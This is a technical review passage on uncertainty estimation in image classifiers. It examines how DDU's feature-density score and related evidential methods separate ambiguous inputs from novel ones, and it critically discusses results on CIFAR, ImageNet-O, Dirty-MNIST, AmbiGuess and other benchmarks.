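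The comparison is limited because calibration error doesn't measure how well the Gaussians would rank images by ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues also don't report whether a correction like temperature scaling, which reduces the softmax's calibration error, would help the Gaussians. Still, the softmax is the safer choice, since it was trained to predict labels and is already computed.

### Both scores in one Dirichlet distribution

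These arguments apply to outputs that are a single set of class probabilities. Evidential deep learning, introduced in 2018, instead trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The average probability for class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of the parameters, and a larger sum means less spread around that average.

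The parameters behave like label counts. With the classes 4 and 9, the parameters (51, 51) and (1, 1) both average to an even split, but the first pair corresponds to many conflicting labels and the second to hardly any labels. A single output can therefore provide both scores, with the average showing ambiguity and the total showing novelty.

Getting a network to learn the total is difficult. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) proves that minimizing the standard training loss does not achieve this. The loss includes a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from a chosen prior. For a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data, the best parameter for each class $c$ is the prior's plus $p(c \mid x)/\lambda$. Because the class probabilities sum to 1, the total is the prior's total plus $1/\lambda$ for every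 input from the training distribution. With ten classes, a prior of 1 for each and $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 20 for all of these inputs, however many training examples lie nearby.

Their alternative computes the total from a density:

$$\alpha_c(x) = a_c + n\, d(x)\, p_c(x)$$

Here $a_c$ is the prior, $n$ the number of training examples, $d(x)$ an estimated density and $p_c(x)$ the probability from an ordinary classifier. With a prior of 1 for each class, the formula gives results like these:

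| Input | $n\,d(x)$ | Classifier (4, 9) | Parameters | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 100 | (0.99, 0.01) | (100, 2) | (0.98, 0.02) | 102 |
| Scrawl | 100 | (0.5, 0.5) | (51, 51) | (0.5, 0.5) | 102 |
| Shoe | about 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |

Like DDU, this keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart because the density and the classifier are separate models. For CIFAR-10, the two methods even use the same kind of density, GDA on the 640 features of a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The Dirichlet adds a usable prediction for the shoe. Its average moves to an even split without a threshold, while DDU leaves the softmax output confident and relies on a threshold to reject it.

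Carlotti and colleagues also removed one component at a time and found that the ability to detect novelty came entirely from the density. Without the density, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.900 to 0.504, about chance. Without the classifier, the AUROC stayed at 0.900, but accuracy fell to 10%.

Carlotti and colleagues consider their use of density more principled than DDU's because it follows from a count of nearby training examples. But a density must be multiplied by the volume of a neighbourhood to give a count, and someone has to choose that volume. They include a scale parameter for the density and report that their results are robust to it, but the total still has no natural unit, like DDU's density score.

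An earlier design mixes the two scores more thoroughly. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, also fit Gaussians to spectrally normalized features, but use the density to shrink the logits:

$$\alpha_c(x) = e^{\,s(x)\,\ell_c(x)}$$

The factor $s(x)$ is the log-density, rescaled so that the lowest training value is 0 and the highest is 1. For a shoe with $s = 0$, every parameter is 1 and the average is an even split. Multiplying by $s$ has the same effect on the average as temperature scaling with a separate temperature of $1/s$ for each input.

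But a scrawl can end up with the same parameters. Even if its density is high, logits of (0, 0) give parameters of (1, 1) for any $s$. Training pushes the parameters toward these values, because the loss penalizes every parameter except the labelled class's for moving away from 1. If people label the scrawl a 4 half the time and a 9 the other half, the penalty pulls both parameters toward 1.

Yoon and Kim's results fit this concern. They used the largest average probability as the aleatoric score and the total as the epistemic score, and tested how well each detected novel images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.8550 and 0.8554. The two scores were within 0.0004 of each other in all four pairs of datasets. The aleatoric score was therefore not measuring ambiguity alone, since it detected novel images about as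 well as the epistemic score did. The design did improve detection and calibration over standard evidential networks, as intended.

### Reading distance as ambiguity

All these designs treat low density as a sign of novelty, and so do *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) and Valdenegro-Toro.

In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assignment for systems that detect pedestrians in video. They fit one Gaussian to the features of all detections in a calibration set and treat the Mahalanobis distance from its mean as aleatoric, reasoning that blur, poor light and obstructions push features away from the typical ones. Their epistemic score combines three other measurements: how well nearby calibration examples support the input, how many directions those neighbours vary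 in, and how much the features change from layer to layer.

A low density can be read as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty because it indicates that an input is unusual but not why. A blurred pedestrian is unusual among sharp ones, and the blur has also destroyed detail that no amount of training can recover. The data also favour the aleatoric reading because the calibration and test detections come from the same video sequences. An input as foreign as a shoe among digits is therefore unlikely to appear, and image quality accounts for more of the unusual inputs.

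The evidence for these labels is weaker than the evidence that the scores are useful. In one video sequence, the distance had a correlation of 0.48 with detection error, but a good epistemic score should also rise with error, so this result doesn't show which label fits the distance. Over 21,324 detections, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.048. But Kumar and colleagues chose the weights in the epistemic score partly to make this correlation small, and with equal weights its average size was 0.23. Even a low correlation can't show which score deserves which label, because swapping their names would leave it unchanged.

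Across five detectors of different sizes, the epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest, while the distance stayed between 0.33 and 0.39. This would be expected if the epistemic score reflects the model's limits, although the weights differed between detectors. Using the scores separately to decide when to run a larger detector saved 58% of the computation on average, compared with 45% for a single combined score.

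If Kumar and colleagues added thousands of blurred pedestrians to the calibration set, the Gaussian would widen and their distances from it would shrink, but each blurred figure would be just as hard to make out. The distance therefore can't measure uncertainty that more data can't reduce. Conversely, DDU's density score counts the same blurred pedestrian as novel, although part of the difficulty would remain after training on many more like it.

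## How well does the density score detect novel inputs?

To test a novelty score, researchers usually train a network on one image collection and then measure how well the score separates that collection's test images from images in another collection.

### The CIFAR benchmarks

In work published between 2021 and 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues ran their main tests on the Wide-ResNet-28-10 network and averaged each result over 25 runs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the novel images came from SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, they came from SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

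The comparison included the energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$. It reflects how large the logits are, which can't be recovered from the softmax probabilities. DUQ has no CIFAR-100 results because its training did not converge on that dataset.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
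|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Energy score | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.813 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

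DDU has the highest AUROC of the single-network methods in every column, and its network classifies CIFAR-10 as accurately as an ordinary one. DDU also roughly matches the ensemble of five networks. The ensemble is better at detecting CIFAR-100 images, while DDU is clearly better at detecting house numbers (SVHN) with a network trained on CIFAR-100. The other differences are small. For detecting SVHN with networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gap of about 0.001 is smaller than the uncertainty reported for either method.

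DDU's advantage over softmax entropy depends on which novel images are used. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 compares a CIFAR-10 image with a house number, entropy wrongly ranks the CIFAR-10 image as more novel in 5.6% of pairs, and DDU does so in 2.1%. When the novel images come from CIFAR-100, DDU reduces the error rate only from 10.6% to 8.7%. SNGP's error rate on those images is 0.2 percentage points higher than DDU's.

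DDU's lead over softmax entropy also depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC on house numbers was 0.948, against 0.938 for softmax entropy, so the lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.010. DDU was still the best single-network method with ResNet-50 and with the two other architectures tested, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121.

### Why similar images are harder to detect

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers are easier to separate from the training classes than CIFAR-100 images are. CIFAR-100 contains wolves and pickup trucks, which are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes but look much like its dogs and trucks. The two datasets also have the same image size and original source, so no difference in format helps identify the novel images.

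Training makes the problem worse. To put spaniels and greyhounds in one class, a network has to discount many differences in fur, ears and build, including some that distinguish a wolf from a dog. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in much more than these details.

The density score has a further difficulty with small differences, because it adds up deviations in every direction of feature space. Suppose the 640 features of a class follow its Gaussian exactly. The squared distance of a familiar image from the class mean then averages 640, with a standard deviation of about 36. Suppose also that a kind of novel image has the same spread but a mean displaced by $\delta$ standard deviations. This adds $\delta^2$ to the average squared distance:

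| Displacement $\delta$ | Added to the squared distance | AUROC of the density score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.97 |

A detector that measured only the direction of the displacement would easily detect a displacement of 4, with an AUROC of 0.998. The density score combines deviations in all 640 directions, so ordinary variation in the other 639 mostly hides the displacement. A visually distant image is likely to deviate in many directions. One standard deviation in each of a hundred directions gives the same total displacement as ten in a single direction, and the density score detects both equally well.

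Some test images are also wrongly labeled as novel. Tiny-ImageNet includes tabby cats and golden retrievers, which a CIFAR-10 network should recognize as cats and dogs. Unless the testers remove such images, even a perfect novelty detector would score below 1.

The choice of covariance also matters more when the novel images are similar to the training images. Mukhoti and colleagues found that one covariance shared by all classes, as in the Mahalanobis score, was better than a separate one for each class only against SVHN. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the shared covariance scored 0.984 against SVHN, compared with 0.979 for separate covariances. Separate covariances scored higher against CIFAR-100 (0.913 compared with 0.829) and Tiny-ImageNet (0.911 compared with 0.825).

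### ImageNet-O

The largest of the original tests used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a collection called ImageNet-O as the novel images. Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with ensembles of three networks:

| AUROC | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.514 | 0.527 | 0.507 |
| Energy score | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| DDU | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.543 |
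| Three networks, predictive entropy | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.587 |
| Three networks, mutual information | 0.624 | 0.648 | 0.606 |

DDU leads by a wide margin on the two residual networks. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, it falls behind the ensemble.

These margins overstate DDU's advantage because of how ImageNet-O was built. It contains only photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. The images were selected for fooling softmax confidence, so softmax entropy unsurprisingly does little better than chance. The ensembles probably suffer too, since networks trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. The images were not selected for high feature density, so the test is fairer to DDU than to its competitors.

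ImageNet-O is still useful as a stress test because a system that relies on softmax confidence will accept this kind of image. DDU detects some of these images, but an AUROC of 0.713 means that when a novel image is paired with a familiar one, the novel image gets the higher density about 29% of the time.

### DDU's ranking in 2026

The benchmark in *probly* compares DDU with more than twenty other methods on novel images that were not selected to fool a softmax. It uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and runs each method three times. It divides the novel images into "near" collections, which resemble the training classes, and "far" collections, which do not.

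For CIFAR-10, the near collection is CIFAR-100, and the far result averages four others, including SVHN. ImageNet has two near collections, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's. NINCO has 5,879 images, and its makers inspected all of them to make sure none showed an ImageNet class. The far collections are photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

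| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU is the best method that uses a single network. It ranks fifth of 27 on near images and fourth on far ones, close to an ensemble that took about ten times as long to train. This supports the original CIFAR results.

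The methods that beat DDU on both CIFAR-10 tests all combine several networks. The credal wrapper, for example, reuses the deep ensemble's ten networks. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class, and measures how much the entropy can vary within those limits. Its lead over the ordinary ensemble comes entirely from how it measures disagreement.

On ImageNet, DDU ranks eighth of 24 on far images, slightly above the ordinary network. On near images it ties for 21st, almost 0.1 below the ordinary network. Temperature scaling beats DDU on both.

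With a ResNet-50, DDU's AUROC is similar on ImageNet-O (0.713) and on the near images here (0.681), but the ordinary network's AUROC rises from 0.514 on ImageNet-O to 0.777 on the near images. Most of DDU's large lead on ImageNet-O therefore seems to come from the softmax doing poorly on images selected to fool it.

ImageNet's classes may also make near images easier to detect with softmax entropy. They include more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network given an unfamiliar breed can divide its probability among several similar ones, which raises the entropy. A CIFAR-10 network has only one dog class, so it can confidently classify a wolf as a dog.

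Two things may have hurt DDU's density on ImageNet. First, the dataset has too few training images per class to fit the covariances without some adjustment. Second, the *probly* team started from standard pretrained weights and trained for 20 more epochs (passes through the training set), while Mukhoti and colleagues trained for 90. The features had therefore largely formed before spectral normalization could affect them. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations, but many people who use large image networks also start from pretrained weights.

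The division into near and far collections only roughly predicts how hard images are to detect as novel. The ensemble of ten had a higher AUROC on NINCO, a near collection (0.849), than on the far collections textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). Its AUROC on SSB-hard, also a near collection, was 0.717, so SSB-hard accounts for most of the difficulty of the near images.

### Handwritten characters

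Digit datasets are easier, and several methods now score close to 1 on them. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) used DDU as a baseline for a method that gives one network ten output layers and trains them to make different predictions on unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested whether the networks could distinguish ordinary digits from clothing, Japanese characters and letters in other alphabets.

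Over ten runs, DDU had an AUROC of 0.998, the highest of all the methods. The best version of the new method reached 0.995 and an ensemble of five networks 0.990, while softmax entropy from a single network already reached 0.977. These scores leave so little room for improvement that the test can identify a poor method but is little help in choosing among good ones.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, fit DDU's Gaussians to features from an earlier layer so that they could add novelty detection to trained networks without retraining them. The features of an earlier layer may not have collapsed even if the last features have.

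To find a suitable layer, they measure how much of the variation in its output lies within classes:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{total}})}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the variances on the diagonal of a covariance matrix. A value near zero means the images of each class have almost identical outputs. The method also checks how accurately the layer classifies images by their nearest class mean. It then chooses the most accurate layer among those with $r$ above 0.2, compresses its output and fits one Gaussian per class.

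On Dirty-MNIST, with clothing as the novel images, using features from an earlier layer raised the AUROC of a VGG-16 from 0.93 to 1.0. A ResNet-18 scored 0.99 whether it used the earlier layer, spectral normalization or neither. On ImageNet-O, DDU did worst with VGG networks, so the VGG-16 result suggests that an earlier layer can help where the last one fails. But clothing is easy to tell from digits, so the gain may not carry over to novel classes that resemble the training classes.

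### Driving scenes

*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) adapts DDU to a driving system that predicts what occupies the space around a car. The system combines images from six cameras into a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 cubes, each half a metre wide, and assigns every cube to one of 17 classes, including empty space. *OCCUQ* replaces the system's final classification layers with a small spectrally normalized network and fits one Gaussian per class to the features of individual cubes.

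This setting avoids ImageNet's shortage of examples because each cube has only 32 features and the team fitted the Gaussians on up to 200 million cubes per class.

The novel inputs were camera images corrupted in five ways, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity. These are examples of dataset shift, because the classes stay the same. Each scene's score was the average uncertainty of its cubes.

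| Method | AUROC, whole scene corrupted | AUROC, front camera corrupted | Time per scene (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| MC dropout with five runs | 0.630 | 0.512 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.696 | 0.553 | 2.11 | 35.5 |
| DDU adaptation | 0.802 | 0.578 | 0.45 | 7.1 |

The density score is clearly the best at detecting corruptions of the whole scene, and it needs about a fifth of the ensemble's time and memory. The team scored the ensemble only by predictive entropy, which also rises for ambiguous cubes. Scoring it by mutual information instead might have narrowed the gap.

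With an AUROC of 0.802, the score is still far from dependable at detecting novel inputs. At a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one kind of scene (clean or corrupted), it misclassified 56% of the other kind. When only the front camera was corrupted, that error rate rose to 94%, close to the 95% expected from guessing.

Detection was much worse with larger cubes. With a coarse grid of 20 × 20 × 2, the AUROC for whole-scene corruptions was only 0.580. Heidrich and colleagues suggest that smaller cubes are less ambiguous and therefore give more accurate Gaussians. But the coarse grid also had 256 features per cube instead of 32, so the number of features may be part of the reason.

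### Brain signals

DDU has had less success with brain signals. Some brain-computer interfaces let people control a device by imagining movements, which the system recognizes from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. The system should do nothing if the user imagines a movement it has never learned. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) left one movement out of training and tested whether seven methods, including DDU, could detect it.

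Deep ensembles and MC dropout detected the new movement best, but even they reached an AUROC of only up to 0.7. DDU did worse, although the researchers had thought it might have an advantage because these signals are noisy and it scores ambiguity separately. For many users, the familiar movements varied so much that they could appear more uncertain than the new one. Detection was better for users whose familiar movements the system could already classify well.

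## Do the scores separate ambiguous from novel digits?

Testing the split requires familiar digits that are truly ambiguous, and MNIST has very few. Among the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy, *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) found only 18 that seemed to fit more than one digit. The other 282 included unrecognizable images and ordinary digits that were difficult for the network. Because MNIST has so few ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues generated their own.

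### Making ambiguous digits

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues made their dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn any such code back into an image. They encoded two to four digits of different classes, took a random weighted average of the codes, and decoded the result (*Synthesizing an ambiguous version of MNIST step-by-step*). Averaging the codes of a 4 and a 9 might produce a scrawl that could be either.

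Many of the averages are not digits. To remove these, the team trained five small networks on ordinary MNIST and discarded every image for which the networks' mutual information was above 0.05. The team also required a predictive entropy of at least 0.05. An ensemble of MNIST networks also supplied the labels. Each image has ten, drawn at random from the ensemble's probabilities, so an image rated 60% likely to be a 4 and 40% likely to be a 9 gets about six 4s and four 9s.

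Dirty-MNIST mixes these images one to one with MNIST. *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, reports a training set of 60,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous examples, which come from 6,000 images with ten labels each. The novel images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes that is not used in training.

The filter leaves the test with clear digits, ambiguous digits and novel images, but no digits that are both ambiguous and novel. For example, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 in unfamiliar handwriting would tend to make the five networks disagree, and the filter would then remove it.

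Weiss and colleagues object that the dataset is circular, because its images were chosen with one uncertainty method and are then used to test others. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the five networks and trained new ones, and these also gave the ambiguous images high entropy. But the new networks learned from an ensemble's labels, so training pushed them to reproduce its probabilities.

Those probabilities may also be wrong, since networks trained only on ordinary digits often fail to identify both classes in a blend. Weiss and colleagues made their own ambiguous digits, each from two known classes. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST ranked the correct two classes highest for only 32% of these images, compared with 95% when the training set also included ambiguous digits.

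Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the images in Ambiguous-MNIST have unambiguous labels. This is probably because the minimum entropy required of an image is low. An image with label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20, four times the minimum, yet its ten labels have a 60% chance of all being the same.

Some images are also repeated. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports 1,392 duplicates among the 12,000 images, leaving 10,608 unique ones. The duplicates are probably concentrated among the most ambiguous digits. Only 26 of about four million candidates had an entropy between 1.4 and 1.6, but the generating code oversamples such rare entropies, so it must draw some images many times. It then divides the draws between the training and test sets, so some test images may be copies of training images.

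### Digits against clothing

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST, including LeNet, a small early network for reading digits. They then measured how well each score separated the Dirty-MNIST test digits from images of clothing.

| AUROC, Dirty-MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | Softmax entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.8423 | 0.7141 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8404 | 0.8901 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.8301 | 0.9991 |

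With the ResNet-18, entropy ranks a digit as more novel than a piece of clothing in about one pair in six. Density makes this mistake in about one pair in 1,100, which is the improvement DDU was designed to produce. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from spectral normalization, because it includes no ResNet-18 trained without it.

Entropy does badly here mainly because of the ambiguous digits, so its AUROC depends on what proportion of the test digits are ambiguous. Suppose clothing has higher entropy than clear digits in 98% of pairs, but higher entropy than ambiguous digits in only 68%. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous digits, the AUROC is 0.83. With six ambiguous digits for every clear one, it falls to 0.72.

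Test sets can differ in their mix of ambiguous and ordinary images, which matters when comparing studies. The DDU paper describes a test set with 10,000 ambiguous and 10,000 ordinary images, but the released version has 60,000 ambiguous images and 10,000 ordinary ones. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) gives the released version's counts for its own tests. An entropy baseline would probably look worse on that version than on the test set the DDU paper describes, even with the same network.

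### Clear digits against ambiguous ones

Separating digits from clothing tests only the novelty score. For the ambiguity score, Mukhoti and colleagues reported calibration errors of 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points on Dirty-MNIST, similar for all three networks. But calibration error doesn't measure how well entropy identifies the ambiguous digits.

Jimenez and Katzfuss measured this directly when they repeated the experiment. They used entropy to separate ordinary MNIST digits from ambiguous ones:

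| Network | AUROC of entropy, clear vs ambiguous |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 with an earlier layer | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with an earlier layer | 0.95 |

Entropy works well in most of these networks, but it does worst in the one that DDU recommends, which uses spectral normalization. On this dataset, entropy's AUROC was 0.97 without spectral normalization and 0.84 with it. The density's AUROC for separating digits from clothing was 0.99 in both cases, so the novelty score didn't noticeably improve. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so the size of the drop in entropy's AUROC is uncertain.

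The AUROC could be high even if the network doesn't recognize ambiguity from the shape of a digit, because every clear digit in this test is handwritten and every ambiguous one comes from an autoencoder. Mukhoti and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the generated images to match MNIST, but other traces of the autoencoder, such as blur, may remain. A network could learn that images with these traces tend to have conflicting labels. A better control would add clear digits generated by the same autoencoder and test whether their entropy stays low.

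*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls Dirty-MNIST the primary community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty. The paper uses one AUROC for clear against ambiguous digits and another for all digits against clothing, then judges by eye how well the two kinds of uncertainty are separated. The AUROC of the *novelty* score for clear against ambiguous digits would also be useful. It should be about 0.5, because ambiguity alone should not make a familiar digit look novel. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlap, but they don't report this AUROC.

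### The point halfway between two classes

There is reason to expect the density score to react to ambiguity. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with class means 4 apart, the ambiguous midpoint had a log-density of −3.8, well above the cutoff of −7. If the means are a distance $d$ apart, the log-density at the midpoint is

$$\log q = -\frac{d^2}{8} - \log 2\pi$$

With means 8 apart, the log density is −9.8 at the midpoint and still −2.5 at the centre of each class. The midpoint is as ambiguous as before, but DDU now classifies it as novel. This happens when the means are more than about 6.4 apart. Training a classifier tends to push the classes apart, so a network that separates clear digits better may reject more ambiguous ones as novel.

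Mukhoti and colleagues raise this objection against DUQ, because its score decays exponentially away from the class centres. A Gaussian density also decays exponentially with squared distance, so the objection applies to DDU too. The entropy score can't correct the mistake, because DDU uses it only if the density is high.

What can protect DDU is its training data. It fits each class's covariance to the training features, so ambiguous training examples make the Gaussians wider. Suppose the clear 4s and 9s are centred 8 apart, and some share of each class's training examples is clustered around the midpoint instead. All clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Refitting the Gaussians gives these log-densities:

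| Share of ambiguous training examples | At the midpoint | At the centre of the clear 4s |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9.8 | −2.5 |
| 1% | −8.7 | −2.6 |
| 10% | −4.9 | −3.0 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.7 |

When the training set has no ambiguous examples, the midpoint looks novel, which is partly correct because the network wasn't trained on anything like it. When half the training examples are ambiguous, as in Dirty-MNIST, the midpoint looks even more familiar than a clear 4.

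The cutoff also protects ambiguous digits from rejection if enough of the familiar examples used to set it are ambiguous. If half of them are, a cutoff that rejects 1% of all familiar examples can reject at most 2% of the ambiguous ones. If only one in a hundred is, the same cutoff could reject every ambiguous example. Ordinary MNIST is closer to the second case, since the 18 ambiguous digits that Weiss and colleagues picked out are less than 0.2% of its test set.

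Dirty-MNIST is therefore a favourable test for DDU. DDU's success shows that density can separate clothing from ambiguous digits when the training set contains thousands of such digits, but not that DDU would treat a rare ambiguous digit as in-distribution after training on mostly clear ones.

But wider Gaussians also assign high density to the whole region between the classes, even where there are few training examples. If a shoe's features fall at the midpoint, its log-density is also −3.0, and DDU will classify it as an ambiguous digit.

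### Ambiguity made without a classifier

Weiss and colleagues designed a generator, AmbiGuess, to avoid the circularity. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes and pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters. Codes from the gap between the clusters should produce images that mix only those two digits. The label probabilities come from a part of the autoencoder that scores how well a code fits each class, so no digit classifier is used to select or label the images. For the test set, the team kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

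An ideal classifier would be right about half the time on such images but nearly always have the label among its top two choices. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits came close, at 53% and 98%. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the figures were 72% and 91%, which suggests its images are less evenly balanced between two digits.

Weiss and colleagues also count a higher average entropy in favour of AmbiGuess, 1.22 compared with 0.88 for Ambiguous-MNIST, but this is less convincing. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. An average of 1.22 exceeds both figures, so the networks must also have given some probability to other digits.

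The same experiment partly fills the gap left by Dirty-MNIST's filter. The AmbiGuess images are both novel and ambiguous for networks trained only on ordinary digits. The average entropy of these networks on the images was 0.73 instead of 1.22. A network can therefore underestimate ambiguity when it has seen no similar examples, which supports DDU's rule of ignoring the entropy of novel inputs.

The team then compared 16 uncertainty scores, using networks trained on the mixture so that the ambiguous digits would be familiar. They left out DDU because it doesn't give a single score, but they included two similar methods. One is a Mahalanobis distance from the training examples of the predicted class, and the other is a density estimated from those examples without assuming a Gaussian shape. Each AUROC below measures how well a score separates one kind of image from ordinary digits. The corrupted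 images are digits altered in ways that leave their labels unchanged.

| Score | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Non-Gaussian density | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Entropy detects ambiguity best, and the Mahalanobis distance detects novelty best, which supports DDU's use of two different measurements. Mutual information separates ambiguity from novelty much less well, since it detects ambiguous digits almost as easily as clothing. On this evidence, distance in feature space is a more specific sign of novelty than ensemble disagreement.

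The pattern was similar when the team swapped the roles of digits and clothing. For networks trained on clothing, entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 for ambiguous clothing and 0.74 for digits, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.32 and 0.95. The ambiguous clothing is artificial, though, as many of the images look like one item laid over another, such as a shoe over a bag, and would rarely occur in practice.

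The distance and density scores vary with ambiguity as well as novelty, although Weiss and colleagues take the low values for ambiguous digits as confirmation that these scores detect only novelty. A score unrelated to ambiguity would have an AUROC of 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually ranks ambiguous digits as *less* novel than ordinary ones. Reversing the non-Gaussian density score would even give a fairly good ambiguity detector, with an AUROC of 0.83.

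The reversal doesn't hurt novelty detection here, because it keeps ambiguous digits from being mistaken for novel ones. But it may result from how the images were generated. Autoencoders tend to smooth out the irregularities of handwriting, so generated digits may lie closer to the average in most directions of feature space. This could hide the effect of lying between two classes, both here and in Dirty-MNIST. Handwritten ambiguous digits would be a harder test because they keep those irregularities.

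*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) offers a comparison from emotion recognition that uses photographs of faces instead of generated images. It treats a face as ambiguous if human annotators disagree about it. The system is meant to defer on ambiguous faces and reject inputs from other sources. Its aleatoric score detected high disagreement with an AUROC of 0.897, but its epistemic score did almost as well, at 0.861. The two scores together still placed most ambiguous faces and novel inputs in different regions. A novelty score can therefore be useful in a pair even if it responds strongly to ambiguity, but a fixed cutoff on that score alone would be risky.

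### Adding more training data

When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on growing parts of Dirty-MNIST, to check that density rises with more data and entropy stays level, they also trained five-network ensembles on the same data. The table gives averages over the test set:

| Share of Dirty-MNIST | Examples per class | Entropy | Log-density | Mutual information of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | 0.741 | $-2.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.048 |
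| 2% | about 240 | 0.658 | $-7.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.045 |
| 10% | about 1,200 | 0.830 | −1,279 | 0.029 |

As predicted, average entropy shows no clear trend, falling and then rising. This is only weak evidence that entropy measures irreducible uncertainty, because the average can stay about the same even if the entropies of individual images change a great deal.

The singular covariances described earlier are a more serious problem for the density figures. The enormous values persist at 2% and disappear at 10%, when the covariances can have full rank. Some of the 1,200 examples in each class are near-copies because each ambiguous image has ten labels, but the 600 or so ordinary digits are enough for full rank.

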